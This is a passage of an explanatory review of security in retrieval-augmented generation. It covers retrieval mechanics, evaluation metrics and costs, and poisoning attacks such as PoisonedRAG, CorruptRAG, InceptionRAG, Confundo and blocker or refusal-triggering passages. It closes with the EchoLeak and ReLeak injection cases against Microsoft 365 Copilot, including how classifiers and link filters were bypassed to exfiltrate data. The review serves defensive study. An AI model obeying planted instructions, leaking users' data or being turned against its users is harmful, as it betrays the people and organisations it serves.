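# Security of retrieval-augmented generation: attacks through documents, defences that analyse retrieved text, and what they cost

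## How a retrieval-augmented system works and where attackers can reach it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a search engine with a language model to answer questions. Software fetches passages from a document store, called the corpus, and places them in the model's prompt with the question. The model can then use information that wasn't in its training data, such as this morning's price list or a hospital's own records, and the operator can update that information by changing a file instead of retraining the model.

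Anyone who writes a document that the system later fetches has written part of the prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat this as the central problem of the field and write that an attacker "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt".

Attacks on the components of RAG systems are public, and some are "déjà exploitées" (already exploited), according to ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI said this when presenting its guide to securing such systems, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, issued on 17 November 2026. The presentation names no victims and gives no counts, so the scale of the exploitation is unclear. ANSSI's earlier guide covered generative AI in general, and CERT-FR (2026), the French government's incident-response centre, cited it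 in an overview of threats.

### From document to answer

A company that sells pumps might have an assistant that answers staff questions using the company's shared drive and a nightly copy of several suppliers' websites. An employee asks it how long the warranty on a certain pump lasts.

Before a user asks a question, software splits every document into passages, each a paragraph or two long. *RAGMark* (2026), a benchmark that times each stage of a RAG system, splits a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into about 9.2 million passages averaging about 215 words. A small neural network, the embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (commonly 768). Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The vectors are stored in an index, which takes up about 14 gigabytes for the Wikipedia passages at two bytes per number.

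Most attackers insert their text here. Any employee with edit rights to the shared drive can change what enters the index, and so can anyone who runs or can comment on one of the supplier sites. None of them needs access to the index itself. *Securing RAG* (2025) accordingly starts its map of the attack surface with data preparation and storage.

The employee's question passes through an embedding model too. The retriever, the component that searches the index, then scores each passage *p* against the question *q* by how nearly their vectors point in the same direction. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

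s(q, p) = e(q) · e(p) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(p)‖)

Here e(q) and e(p) are the two vectors. The dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. Vectors with the same direction score 1. Some systems skip the division and use the dot product alone. As Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, formalise the next step, the retriever maps the question and the corpus D to the set D(q) of the *k* most relevant documents. Leaving ties aside, that set is

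D(q) = { p ∈ D : fewer than k passages in D score above s(q, p) }

Researchers mostly test with *k* set to 5 or 10. Neither formula accounts for whether a passage is true or who wrote it. A passage that restates the question tends to score well, and attackers exploit this in the documents they plant.

If the company rents its index and model from a cloud provider, the provider may see both the question and the passages at this stage. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare this arrangement with running everything on the user's own device, which keeps the data local but limits the operator to a small index and a weaker model.

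A retriever is fast because the passage vectors are computed before a query arrives, but this makes its comparison rough. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and one candidate passage together, scores the pair, and reorders the retriever's candidates. Attackers seldom reach either component directly, but they can add text to a query that shifts its vector, or tamper with a retrieval model that an operator later downloads. Xu and colleagues count only five of 64 attack papers that mainly use these methods.

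The system then pastes the surviving passages into a prompt with the operator's instructions and the question. Because the prompt has limited length, even a malicious passage that the model ignores can do damage by taking the place of a legitimate one. Palanisamy and colleagues consider this assembly step, including how passages are ordered and truncated, an important and underexplored weak point.

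The last component is the generator, the language model that writes the answer. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the prompt and what it has written so far. It receives the instructions, question and passages as a single sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to treat the operator's instructions differently from quoted text, but nothing strictly enforces that distinction. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where the generator follows instructions hidden in a retrieved passage as if its user or operator had given them. The answer then goes to the employee, who can now read material drawn from documents she may not have had permission to open.

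### Attackers, access and harm

At first, an outsider who publishes a web page can do little beyond writing it. They do not know whether the system will copy the page or which passages it will compete with, and they cannot see any of the scores.

An insider who edits a shared file is better placed than an outsider, because she knows the company's writing style and the questions her colleagues ask, and her text comes from a source the company trusts. This case is hard enough that *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), a study of filters for retrieved documents, excludes well-written falsehoods from legitimate sources.

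Ordinary users add nothing to the corpus, but they can learn about its contents by asking questions. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of someone who questions a medical assistant to find out whether a particular diagnosis appears in its index, and so learns something about a named patient. Another customer on the same servers may also learn what users ask, even without access to the assistant. Customers share hardware and sometimes caches, which store finished work for reuse, so one customer can infer from the speed of its own responses what another has been asking.

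One person can hold several of these positions. Kumar and Sahaym assume an attacker who inserts documents, chooses every word of them, and then asks questions as a user to see whether a document got through. This attacker also knows the defence's algorithm and thresholds but cannot alter the models. The assumption of full knowledge follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design.

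Papers also classify attackers by what they know about the models. A black-box attacker cannot see inside them, while a white-box attacker knows the parameters of at least one. Arzanipour and colleagues combine this distinction with knowledge of the data, and reserve the word "insider" for people who can inspect the models. In their scheme, the employee with edit rights to a shared drive is an "aware observer", because she knows the documents but cannot inspect the models. Outsiders can sometimes have white-box access too, because many embedding models are free to download. An outsider who correctly guesses which one the operator chose can get its parameters.

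The harms fall under the traditional headings of information security, which ANSSI's guide also uses. An attack on integrity makes the system give an answer the attacker chose, such as that the pump's warranty lasts two years instead of five. An attack on availability makes the system refuse or fail to answer a legitimate question. An attack on confidentiality reveals contents of the corpus, such as a supplier's discount, or merely that a certain contract exists. Xu and colleagues note that any of these can escalate into an unsafe action if the assistant can also act, for instance by placing orders.

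Research on attacks and research on defences concentrate on different stages of the system. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 work mainly by planting content before retrieval and 16 by extracting private knowledge. Only one is classed as exploiting the context after retrieval, but the survey classifies attacks by where the attacker first acts, so a planted page that carries hidden commands counts as planting. Of the 56 defence papers, only four mainly protect the corpus itself. The others act at retrieval or afterwards, or control who may read what. Thirty-one of the attacks target questions nobody has asked yet or try to recover as much of an unknown corpus as possible, but only two of the defences address such aims.

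### How researchers score attacks and defences

Most defences that examine retrieved text give each passage a suspicion score and remove passages that score above a threshold. The table shows invented scores for ten passages that one query retrieved, five of them hostile.

| Passage | Author | Suspicion score | Removed at a threshold of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hostile | 0.95 | yes |
| B | hostile | 0.80 | yes |
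| C | honest | 0.70 | yes |
| D | hostile | 0.60 | yes |
| E | hostile | 0.55 | yes |
| F | honest | 0.40 | no |
| G | hostile | 0.35 | no |
| H | honest | 0.30 | no |
| I | honest | 0.20 | no |
| J | honest | 0.10 | no |

The miss rate is the share of hostile passages that get through. Here only G does, one in five, so the miss rate is 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest passages that the defence removes. It is also 20%, because the defence removes C. Together with the threshold, these two rates make up the operating point. Raising the threshold to 0.75 keeps every honest passage but lets three hostile ones through, a miss rate of 60%. Lowering it to 0.32 catches all the hostile passages but also removes two honest ones, C and F.

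AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hostile passage scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. In the table, the hostile passage scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still miss almost every attack. Suppose the attacker rewrites the hostile passages in a way that happens to halve all ten scores. The order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but no score now reaches the 0.50 threshold, so the miss rate is 100%. Kumar and Sahaym got a similar result when they padded hostile medical passages to normal length with shuffled words. Their own detector kept an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the hostile passages at the threshold it used.

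Attack success rate is the percentage of targeted queries for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. If researchers target 100 questions and the system gives that answer to 30, the rate is 30%. This can differ from the miss rate, which counts passages, because a defence may miss passage G but the generator may still reject its claim when four legitimate passages contradict it. A defence could also lower the attack success rate by deleting every passage, but the system would then have no retrieved text to use. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) says that defences are usually evaluated by counting the known attacks they stop. It proposes saving four matched answers for each query, so that the evaluation also shows errors introduced by the defence itself.

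False positives deserve more attention than they get, because they can affect any query, including the great majority that nobody attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a system that retrieves ten legitimate passages per query loses an average of one passage every two queries. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 give no false-positive rate at the operating point in use. Defences are also hard to compare across papers because the papers report different measures as their main results. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) lists these measures, which range from attack success and answer accuracy to detection recall, F1 (a blend of precision and recall) and AUROC.

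### Where the time and money go

The generator accounts for most of the time an undefended query takes. *RAGMark* timed each stage on two Nvidia A100 graphics cards with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Embedding the question took about 7 milliseconds. The search took about 7 milliseconds for one passage and 27 for five, with little further increase up to ten. With ten passages in its prompt, the generator then took 322 milliseconds to produce its first token and 204 to write the rest of a short answer. The whole query took about 560 milliseconds, 94% of it in the generator. The software was not tuned for speed, so the proportions are more informative than the absolute times.

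*From Retrieved Context to Runtime Control* (Feric, Taherin and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, reports a similar split on a compact computer built for use outside data centres. Generation took roughly 90% of the time with models of seven and eight billion parameters, but embedding and search rose to a third of the time with a one-billion-parameter model. Search can also take longer than generation when the index is too big for the graphics card's memory, since searching it from ordinary memory may be slower by orders of magnitude.

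Each extra passage makes the prompt longer, and the generator has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. This takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or 16 billion per token for the Llama model. Attention, the part of the computation that relates tokens to one another, adds work that grows with the square of the prompt's length. In the *RAGMark* runs, the first five passages added 121 milliseconds to the wait for the first token and the next five added 137, so the wait grew only slightly faster than linearly at these lengths. Writing also slows down, because the hardware must read back stored results for all earlier tokens to produce each new one. Between no retrieval and ten passages, writing time rose from 84 to 204 milliseconds, and the energy used by the main card rose from 30 to 158 joules.

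Each additional run of the generator (a generator pass) over the same context repeats all of this work unless the system can reuse stored results. Running passes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. The time a pass takes depends heavily on the length of its output. *RAGMark* ran the generator twice per question, and the pass that asked for an expanded answer took 867 milliseconds to write its output, compared with 102 milliseconds for the pass that asked for a short fact.

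Commercial prices follow the same pattern. In September 2026, OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6 Sol cost 2 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million written (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Ten passages as long as the Wikipedia ones, with a question and some instructions, come to about 3,000 tokens. Reading them costs 0.6 cents, and writing a 200-token answer adds 0.2 cents. Each additional passage adds about 0.06 cents. Processing the full context ten more times, with an answer of the same length each time, would raise the total from 0.8 cents to 8.8 cents.

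OpenAI's top model costs four times as much per token. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, lists it at 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens. Input that has already been processed and cached costs only 40 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate, which gives operators a strong reason to reuse it.

Some checks on retrieved text may make up for part of the time they take. In the *RAGMark* tests, a reranker that kept only the best few of ten passages took 24 milliseconds and saved the generator 233 milliseconds, with almost no change in answer quality. A filter that discards hostile passages before generation shortens the prompt in the same way. A defence that reruns the generator on the full context doesn't save this time, and it repeats the slowest stage with each rerun.

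## Planting false documents that are retrieved and believed

Corpus poisoning means inserting passages into a corpus so that the retriever returns them and they change the answer. A planted passage must rank among the top *k* results for the attacker's target question, and the generator must then base its answer on that passage rather than on the genuine ones retrieved with it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and most later attacks use the same division.

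Getting a false document retrieved can conflict with getting it believed. A passage that only repeats the question is about as similar to the question as a text can be, but it contains no false claim. A convincing false paragraph may share so little wording with the question that the retriever never returns it.

### Why a repeated question ranks so high

Suppose an attacker wants the pump company's assistant to tell staff that the P40 pump's five-year warranty lasts only two years. A toy embedding model could represent each text as four numbers, which count how often the text mentions the pump, the warranty, a length of time, and anything else. The question "How long does the warranty on the P40 pump last?" refers to each of the first three once, so its vector is (1, 1, 1, 0).

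The false claim is "After a change of supplier and a review of costs, cover runs for two years." It doesn't name the pump, and it also mentions suppliers and costs. The table compares it with two genuine pages and shows the effect of the attacker pasting the question in front of it.

| Passage | Pump | Warranty | Time | Other | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest product page | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.53 |
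| Honest warranty terms | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| False claim alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Question, then false claim | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Question alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The claim alone scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / (√3 × √6), or 0.47. Both genuine pages score higher, so if the system retrieves two passages, the false claim does not reach the generator. With the question added before the claim, the planted passage scores 0.80, ranks first and displaces the product page. The genuine pages score lower because they also cover installation, spare parts and exclusions, and each extra subject turns their vectors away from the question.

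Putting the target question at the start of a planted passage also works against real embedding models, which do more than count words. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) did this in *Machine Against the RAG*, and the retriever returned their passages for over 97% of the target questions and never for unrelated ones.

### Five passages among millions

PoisonedRAG joins two texts, one for each condition. The attacker first creates the persuasive text by giving their own language model the question and the false answer, and asking for about 30 words that would lead to that answer. They then ask the model the question with only this text as context, and generate another text if the model doesn't give the false answer. One to three attempts were usually enough. The idea is that a text that leads to the false answer by itself is more likely to do so when the model also sees other passages.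 In one example, the text describes a surprise change of leadership that made Tim Cook the head of OpenAI.

The retrieval part goes at the start of the passage. An attacker who can't see the retriever uses the question itself as this part. One who has the retriever's parameters can search for word substitutions that bring the whole passage's vector closer to the question's.

Zou and colleagues tested this on three public question sets that researchers have used ever since. Natural Questions and HotpotQA come with corpora of 2.7 and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, and MS-MARCO with 8.8 million passages from the web. They picked 100 factual questions from each set, planted five passages per question, and had the system retrieve five. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, and without the attacker having access to the retriever, the attack succeeded 97%, 99% and 91% of the time, respectively.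 Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters didn't raise these rates. A larger corpus also gave little protection, as the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time among 21 million Wikipedia passages.

Tests on Natural Questions show why a planted document needs both the question and the false claims. Documents containing only the question reached the generator every time but produced the false answer for only 3% of questions. Documents containing only the false claims produced it for 69%, and the retriever returned only about half of these documents.

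These results made PoisonedRAG the standard comparison for later work, but they come from a setting that favours the attacker. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so the generator often received only planted text. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five passages, and its success rate fell to between 52% and 72% when the generator worked as an agent that chose its own searches.

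### Making do with one passage

Planting five passages per question is laborious and may attract attention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker needs fewer than five to outnumber the passages that support the right answer. For most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they examined, fewer than three of the top five passages supported it. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one passage, its success rate with four OpenAI models dropped to between 52% and 83%.

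Their own attack, CorruptRAG, presents the genuine passages as outdated. The planted passage contains the question, followed by a note that many outdated texts still give the true answer and that the latest data confirm the false one. This exploits language models' tendency to trust recent information, which is useful when, for example, a price list has changed. One such passage succeeded 84–98% of the time with the same four models, and retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference. In a second version, a language model rewrites the note as ordinary prose, so that it can also affect answers to related questions. The attacker has to know the true answer, but can often get it by asking the system.

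Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, took the idea of a correction further. Their passage of up to 100 words states the false answer and includes the names and terms from the question. It then presents the true answer as an error in earlier sources, gives a reason for the error, and ends by citing an official record. For example, if a television season had 23 episodes, the passage says there were 24 and that older lists had counted a two-part finale as one.

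In tests with four models, removing the denial of the true answer from the planted passage cut the attack's success rate by an average of 17 percentage points, more than any other change. The denial worked better when it named the true answer, even though naming it might seem likely to prompt the model to give that answer. Moving the denial to the end of the passage also weakened it, perhaps because the model had already arrived at the right answer by then.

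The same study is the best evidence on how well these attacks work on newer models, because it covers five of them on eight generators. DenialRAG succeeded 86–94% of the time with the small open model Mistral-7B but only 31–44% with GPT-5.5. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG succeeded about equally often with both, 70–85% of the time with Mistral-7B and 69–91% with GPT-5.5. So an operator who tests a new model with one attack learns little about how well it will resist another.

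Measured success rates for the rewritten CorruptRAG also depend heavily on the test. Zhang and colleagues reported 85–89% on GPT-4o, while Zhurekbay and colleagues got 36–57% with the same model and question sets. One known difference is that the later study kept only questions the system answered correctly before the attack. This excluded questions the system already got wrong, on which the attack may succeed more easily, but it may not explain the whole gap.

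*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a third one-passage attack, which uses a longer false account. The passage acknowledges the old answer, describes fictitious events that overturned it, such as newly catalogued studio contracts, and lists up to 15 institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. The attack succeeded 61–91% of the time with four models of four to eight billion parameters. But the index for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside all 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the passages the retriever could find were planted. Success was highest there and lowest on MS-MARCO, where the index held 9,139 genuine passages. The question sets differ in other ways, but the trend is a reason not to apply the 91% figure to a corpus of millions.

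### Poison that looks harmless

Some early attacks produced strings of near-random words that a simple check could catch. The usual check measures perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model, and is higher for gibberish than for ordinary prose. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) starts from the genuine passage that already ranks first for the question and changes several words at a time, rejecting any version whose perplexity exceeds a limit. A language model then adds a sentence that makes the false claim in the same style as the passage. The finished passages had an average perplexity of 32.4, close to the 28.4 of genuine ones.

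This attack needs the parameters of a retriever and was moderately successful. With one planted passage and a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its success rate was 57.5% on a 361,000-passage version of Natural Questions and 54.8% on the full MS-MARCO corpus. Qian counted a success only if GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the falsehood. Most of the other studies count any answer that contains the false phrase, even if the answer rejects the claim. Under Qian's stricter criterion, PoisonedRAG scored 48.2% instead of its reported 97%, although part of the drop comes from using one passage instead of five, a different corpus and a different generator.

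An attacker can also make planted passages look harmless by splitting a false claim across them, so that no single passage contains it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the attacker wants a system to answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup. The attacker plants one passage stating that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic football tournament and another stating that the same team won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. Neither passage alone identifies the World Cup winner, so a check that examines them one at a time has less to detect. The generator then combines the two passages and draws the false conclusion.

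The attack succeeded for 88.0% of Natural Questions queries and 90.3% of HotpotQA queries on Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though only two of the ten passages retrieved from the full corpora were planted. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, which they attribute to stronger reasoning. Each planted passage ends with a tag that resembles a system label and either marks the claim as reliable or prompts the model to make the link. The attacker finds tags that work by querying the target system, with up to 25 tries for each target question.

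### Surviving the splitter

All the attacks so far assume that a planted passage enters the index in one piece. In practice the attacker publishes a document, and the operator's software cuts it into passages at points the attacker can't predict. A cut can separate the false claim from the repeated question, so that the passage that ranks well no longer contains the claim and the rest of the document ranks badly. Users also phrase questions in their own way. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies overstated the danger by using documents too short to split and questions worded exactly as the attacker expected.

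They then built an attack for these conditions. They trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write the poison by trial and error. Each text earned a reward that added up four scores:

R = R(retrieval) + R(answer) + R(rewording) + R(fluency)

The first score measures similarity to the question, and the second measures whether a stand-in generator gives the desired answer. The third repeats both measurements for reworded versions of the question, and the fourth is higher for texts with low perplexity. During training, the researchers also split each text at a random point and scored whichever half did better. The model therefore learned to repeat the question and the false answer close together, so that a usable fragment remains wherever the text is split.

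A single text planted by Confundo, about 31 words long, succeeded 88% of the time against an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answering questions about the Harry Potter books. The system retrieved three 128-token passages for each question. The next best attack, AuthChain, which invents a chain of expert citations, succeeded 54% of the time. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success by only 7%, compared with 40–50% for earlier attacks. Confundo also succeeded 86–92% of the time against generators it hadn't trained against, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding a reranker reduced its success rate only to 78%.

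The main experiments differ too much for a ranking, but the table shows what each one measured.

| Attack and source | Corpus | Generator | Planted per question | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, 2.7 to 8.8 million passages | eight models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 5 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues | the same three question sets | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 84–98% |
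| DenialRAG, Zhurekbay and colleagues | the same three question sets | eight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 | 1 | 31–94% |
| ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues | samples of the same three, 115 to 9,139 honest passages | four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 1 | 61–91% |
| SilentRetrieval, Qian | Natural Questions (361,000 passages) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 57.5% and 54.8% |
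| InceptionRAG, Zhang and colleagues | Natural Questions and HotpotQA in full | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 88.0% and 90.3% |
| Confundo, Hu and colleagues | Harry Potter questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 88% |

### Slanting opinions and waiting for a word

When a question has no single right answer, an attacker may only want to tilt the response. A company could want lukewarm answers about a rival, for example. Earlier attacks of this kind inserted words into existing documents to signal a point of view, or swapped words to make slanted documents rank higher. Hu and colleagues compared two of these with Confundo on a set of controversial questions, such as whether AI benefits humanity. Without poisoned documents, 6% of the answers from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model were negative in tone. The older attacks raised this to 10% at most, and Confundo raised it to 60%. An automatic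 sentiment classifier scored only the tone of the answers, so the result doesn't show how often they would change readers' opinions.

Phantom, an attack that Chaudhari and colleagues published in 2024, plants a passage that the retriever returns only when a question contains a chosen trigger word. It can therefore affect many questions about the same subject, unlike an attack aimed at a single question. If the trigger is a manufacturer's name, ordinary users will include it in their questions on their own.

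Shafran and colleagues describe three parts of the Phantom passage. The first makes it rank well for questions containing the trigger, the second makes a chosen output more likely, and the third instructs the generator to produce that output. For many aims, including making the system refuse to answer, the instruction works without the second part. The attacker needs the parameters of both the embedding model and the generator, which rules out most outsiders when the operator uses a commercial model.

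### Jamming the system

An attacker may want a question to go unanswered. A restaurant owner might want an assistant to leave out bad reviews, or an employee might want to hide customer complaints. Shafran and colleagues call this attack jamming and the planted passage a blocker document. They point out that a refusal is harder to notice than a false answer. Models often say they lack information or that a request is unsafe, and a refusal contains no claim to check.

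Their blocker starts with the question, like the other planted passages. They compared three ways to produce the rest: a direct instruction to refuse, a text written by another language model, and a text found by search. The search starts with 50 exclamation marks. In each round it picks a random position, tries 32 replacement tokens, and asks the system the question after each change. It keeps the version whose answer is closest in meaning to a refusal. The search needs no knowledge of the system's models, and it beat the direct instruction in many settings.

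The search can run for 1,000 rounds, or about 32,000 trial versions, although it stops early if it succeeds or makes no progress. The system has to index each edit before the attacker can see its effect. A full search might be possible on a site that updates its index constantly, but it would take decades with the pump company's nightly copy.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that takes less effort because it exploits the model's own safety training. The attacker plants a passage containing a request that models learn to refuse, such as one for help making a weapon, along with wording that draws attention to it. The generator then refuses to answer, even though the user's question was innocent. An attacker who knows the retriever can write one passage that works for a group of similar questions.

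The researchers tested the attack on thousands of questions from each of the three usual sets, using the full corpora and eight models. With one planted passage per question and no access to the retriever, they made the system refuse 65–97% of the HotpotQA questions, but only 25–69% for Natural Questions and 25–65% for MS-MARCO. The HotpotQA result may overstate how well the attack works, because the system failed to answer 43% of the HotpotQA questions before any poisoning, compared with 13% in the other sets. The researchers excluded the questions the system had failed to answer, but the models may have been close to refusing many of the rest.

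Both studies suggest that safety training can make a system easier to jam. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable.

An operator might notice an attack that causes refusals by counting them. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes DEJA, an attack that this count would miss because it is designed to produce answers that read well but contain nothing useful. DEJA uses another language model to score how informative each answer is, and repeatedly alters its passages to lower that score.

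### Who could do this, and who has

Public corpora are the easiest places to plant documents. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Review sites and forums accept text from almost anyone, but a burst of similar posts from new accounts may expose the attacker. This is one reason for the interest in attacks that plant only a single passage. Outsiders have more difficulty adding text to a company's internal files, unless a form feeds customer comments into the index.

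Fluent poisoned passages might also get past human moderators. Qian describes a small study, of 150 judgements or documents, in which reviewers rated 78% of the SilentRetrieval passages as likely to survive review, compared with 12% for an older attack that produced gibberish. The reviewers were imagining a moderation process, so the study is weak evidence of what Wikipedia's editors would catch.

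An attacker also has to guess what people will ask. This is easy when a company runs the same compliance questionnaire every quarter, and harder when staff ask their own questions. Confundo's results suggest that the exact wording matters less than it used to, but the attacker still has to predict what the question will be about.

Tests on small open models don't establish how a current commercial system would respond. Larger models were more vulnerable to InceptionRAG's split claims, but GPT-5.5 resisted DenialRAG much better than Mistral-7B did, so it isn't safe to assume that vulnerability rises or falls with model size. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's latest model. Most of the test questions had short factual answers that are easy to score, unlike many office requests.

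There is much less evidence from the live web than from the laboratory. These experiments ran on research copies of public datasets, and Lu and colleagues state that they submitted no poisoned document to a public search engine or a commercial system. The researchers placed their passages straight into an index, whereas a real attacker would first have to get a page crawled and then have it rank against every other page the search engine has indexed. ANSSI's warning that attacks are already in use doesn't show how common planted passages are.

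Hu and colleagues suggest that website owners could poison their own pages to spoil the content for systems that copy it without permission. The poison would not affect human visitors.

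## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A planted passage can do harm by containing an instruction for the generator, as the Phantom passage does, even if it makes no false claim. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker writes the instruction into a document that the retriever later delivers, rather than typing it into the system.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates planted documents that give misleading evidence from those that contain instructions. A false passage about the P40 pump's warranty competes with the genuine warranty terms, and it matters only when someone asks about the warranty. No genuine passage contradicts an instruction to add a supplier's discount to the reply, and the instruction can take effect on any question that retrieves it. The employee may even get the right answer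 about the warranty, with the discount added.

### Why a generator obeys a document

A generator receives instructions and data together in its prompt, as a single sequence of tokens. Software inserts markers to show where the operator's text ends and the user's begins, but these markers are also tokens in that sequence. Database software, by contrast, can receive a command and its data separately, so it stores a customer's name as a name even if someone has typed a command into that field.

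Teaching the model to ignore every command in a document wouldn't work, because users often want it to follow them. An employee might ask the assistant to fill in a warranty claim according to the manufacturer's guide, which consists almost entirely of commands. Whether an instruction is hostile depends on who wrote it and whether the user would approve, and the wording may reveal neither.

Language models also don't behave the same way every time, as Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An instruction that fails once may work when a later question retrieves the same passage, and this remains possible for as long as the passage stays in the index.

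### EchoLeak: from an unread email to a leak

Researchers at the security company Aim Security published an unusually full account of how such an attack works on a commercial product. They found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that answers questions using an employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and published it that June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

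*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that started with an email, which anyone outside the company could send. The email had to rank well for questions the attacker couldn't predict, so the researchers made it long, divided it into sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the same instructions in each section. If Copilot's software split the email into passages, each would cover a different subject and contain a full copy of the instructions. Ravia calls this technique "RAG spraying".

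Microsoft's classifiers were meant to block hostile instructions before they reached the model. The researchers bypassed the classifiers by addressing the instructions to the email's recipient and never mentioning AI.

The employee didn't have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot about one of those subjects, it retrieved the email along with internal material. The model then followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address on the attacker's server.

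An address containing the secret leaks it only when software requests that address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers used that format for an image, because browsers load images without waiting for a click. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, so they used a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list to request the attacker's address, with the secret in it. The email also included an instruction never to refer to the email, which kept it out of the sources that Copilot showed.

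Ravia calls the central flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data elsewhere in its context without the user's explicit consent. Here, Copilot used its access to the company's files on behalf of the email's sender, who had no right to read them.

Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is a demonstration rather than a known theft. Aim sold protection against this kind of attack, so it had an interest in stressing the danger, but Microsoft's fix supports its technical account.

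### Three more ways out

In December 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more ways to steal data through Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each attack again started with an unread email, but they differed in how the data left the company. All three got past Microsoft's safeguards against injection, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026). *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the patch dates.

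| Attack | What sent the data out | Why existing controls failed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A Teams service fetching an image | The service was on the browser's approved list | By June 2025 |
| ReLeak, code | A program run by Copilot's code interpreter | The interpreter's network isolation had a gap | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved files | Background processing of a file that Copilot had created | Browser rules don't cover background processing | 11 November 2026 |
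| ReLeak, images | Microsoft's Bing service fetching an image | Browser rules don't cover requests by Microsoft's servers | 15 November 2026 |

In the attack through saved files, Copilot created a document with a link that contained confidential data. A request containing the data reached the researchers' server between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file. Tamilselvan reports that the timing and technical details were consistent with an automated inspection of links, so a routine check may have sent the stolen data.

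Cato said it knew of no affected customers. Microsoft patched each flaw within about four months of the first report, but Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Each patch blocked one route for data to leave, but Copilot could still take instructions from outside email. Strict file permissions can narrow what Copilot retrieves for an employee, but they didn't solve this problem because the attacker was using the employee's own right to read the files.

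### What tools add

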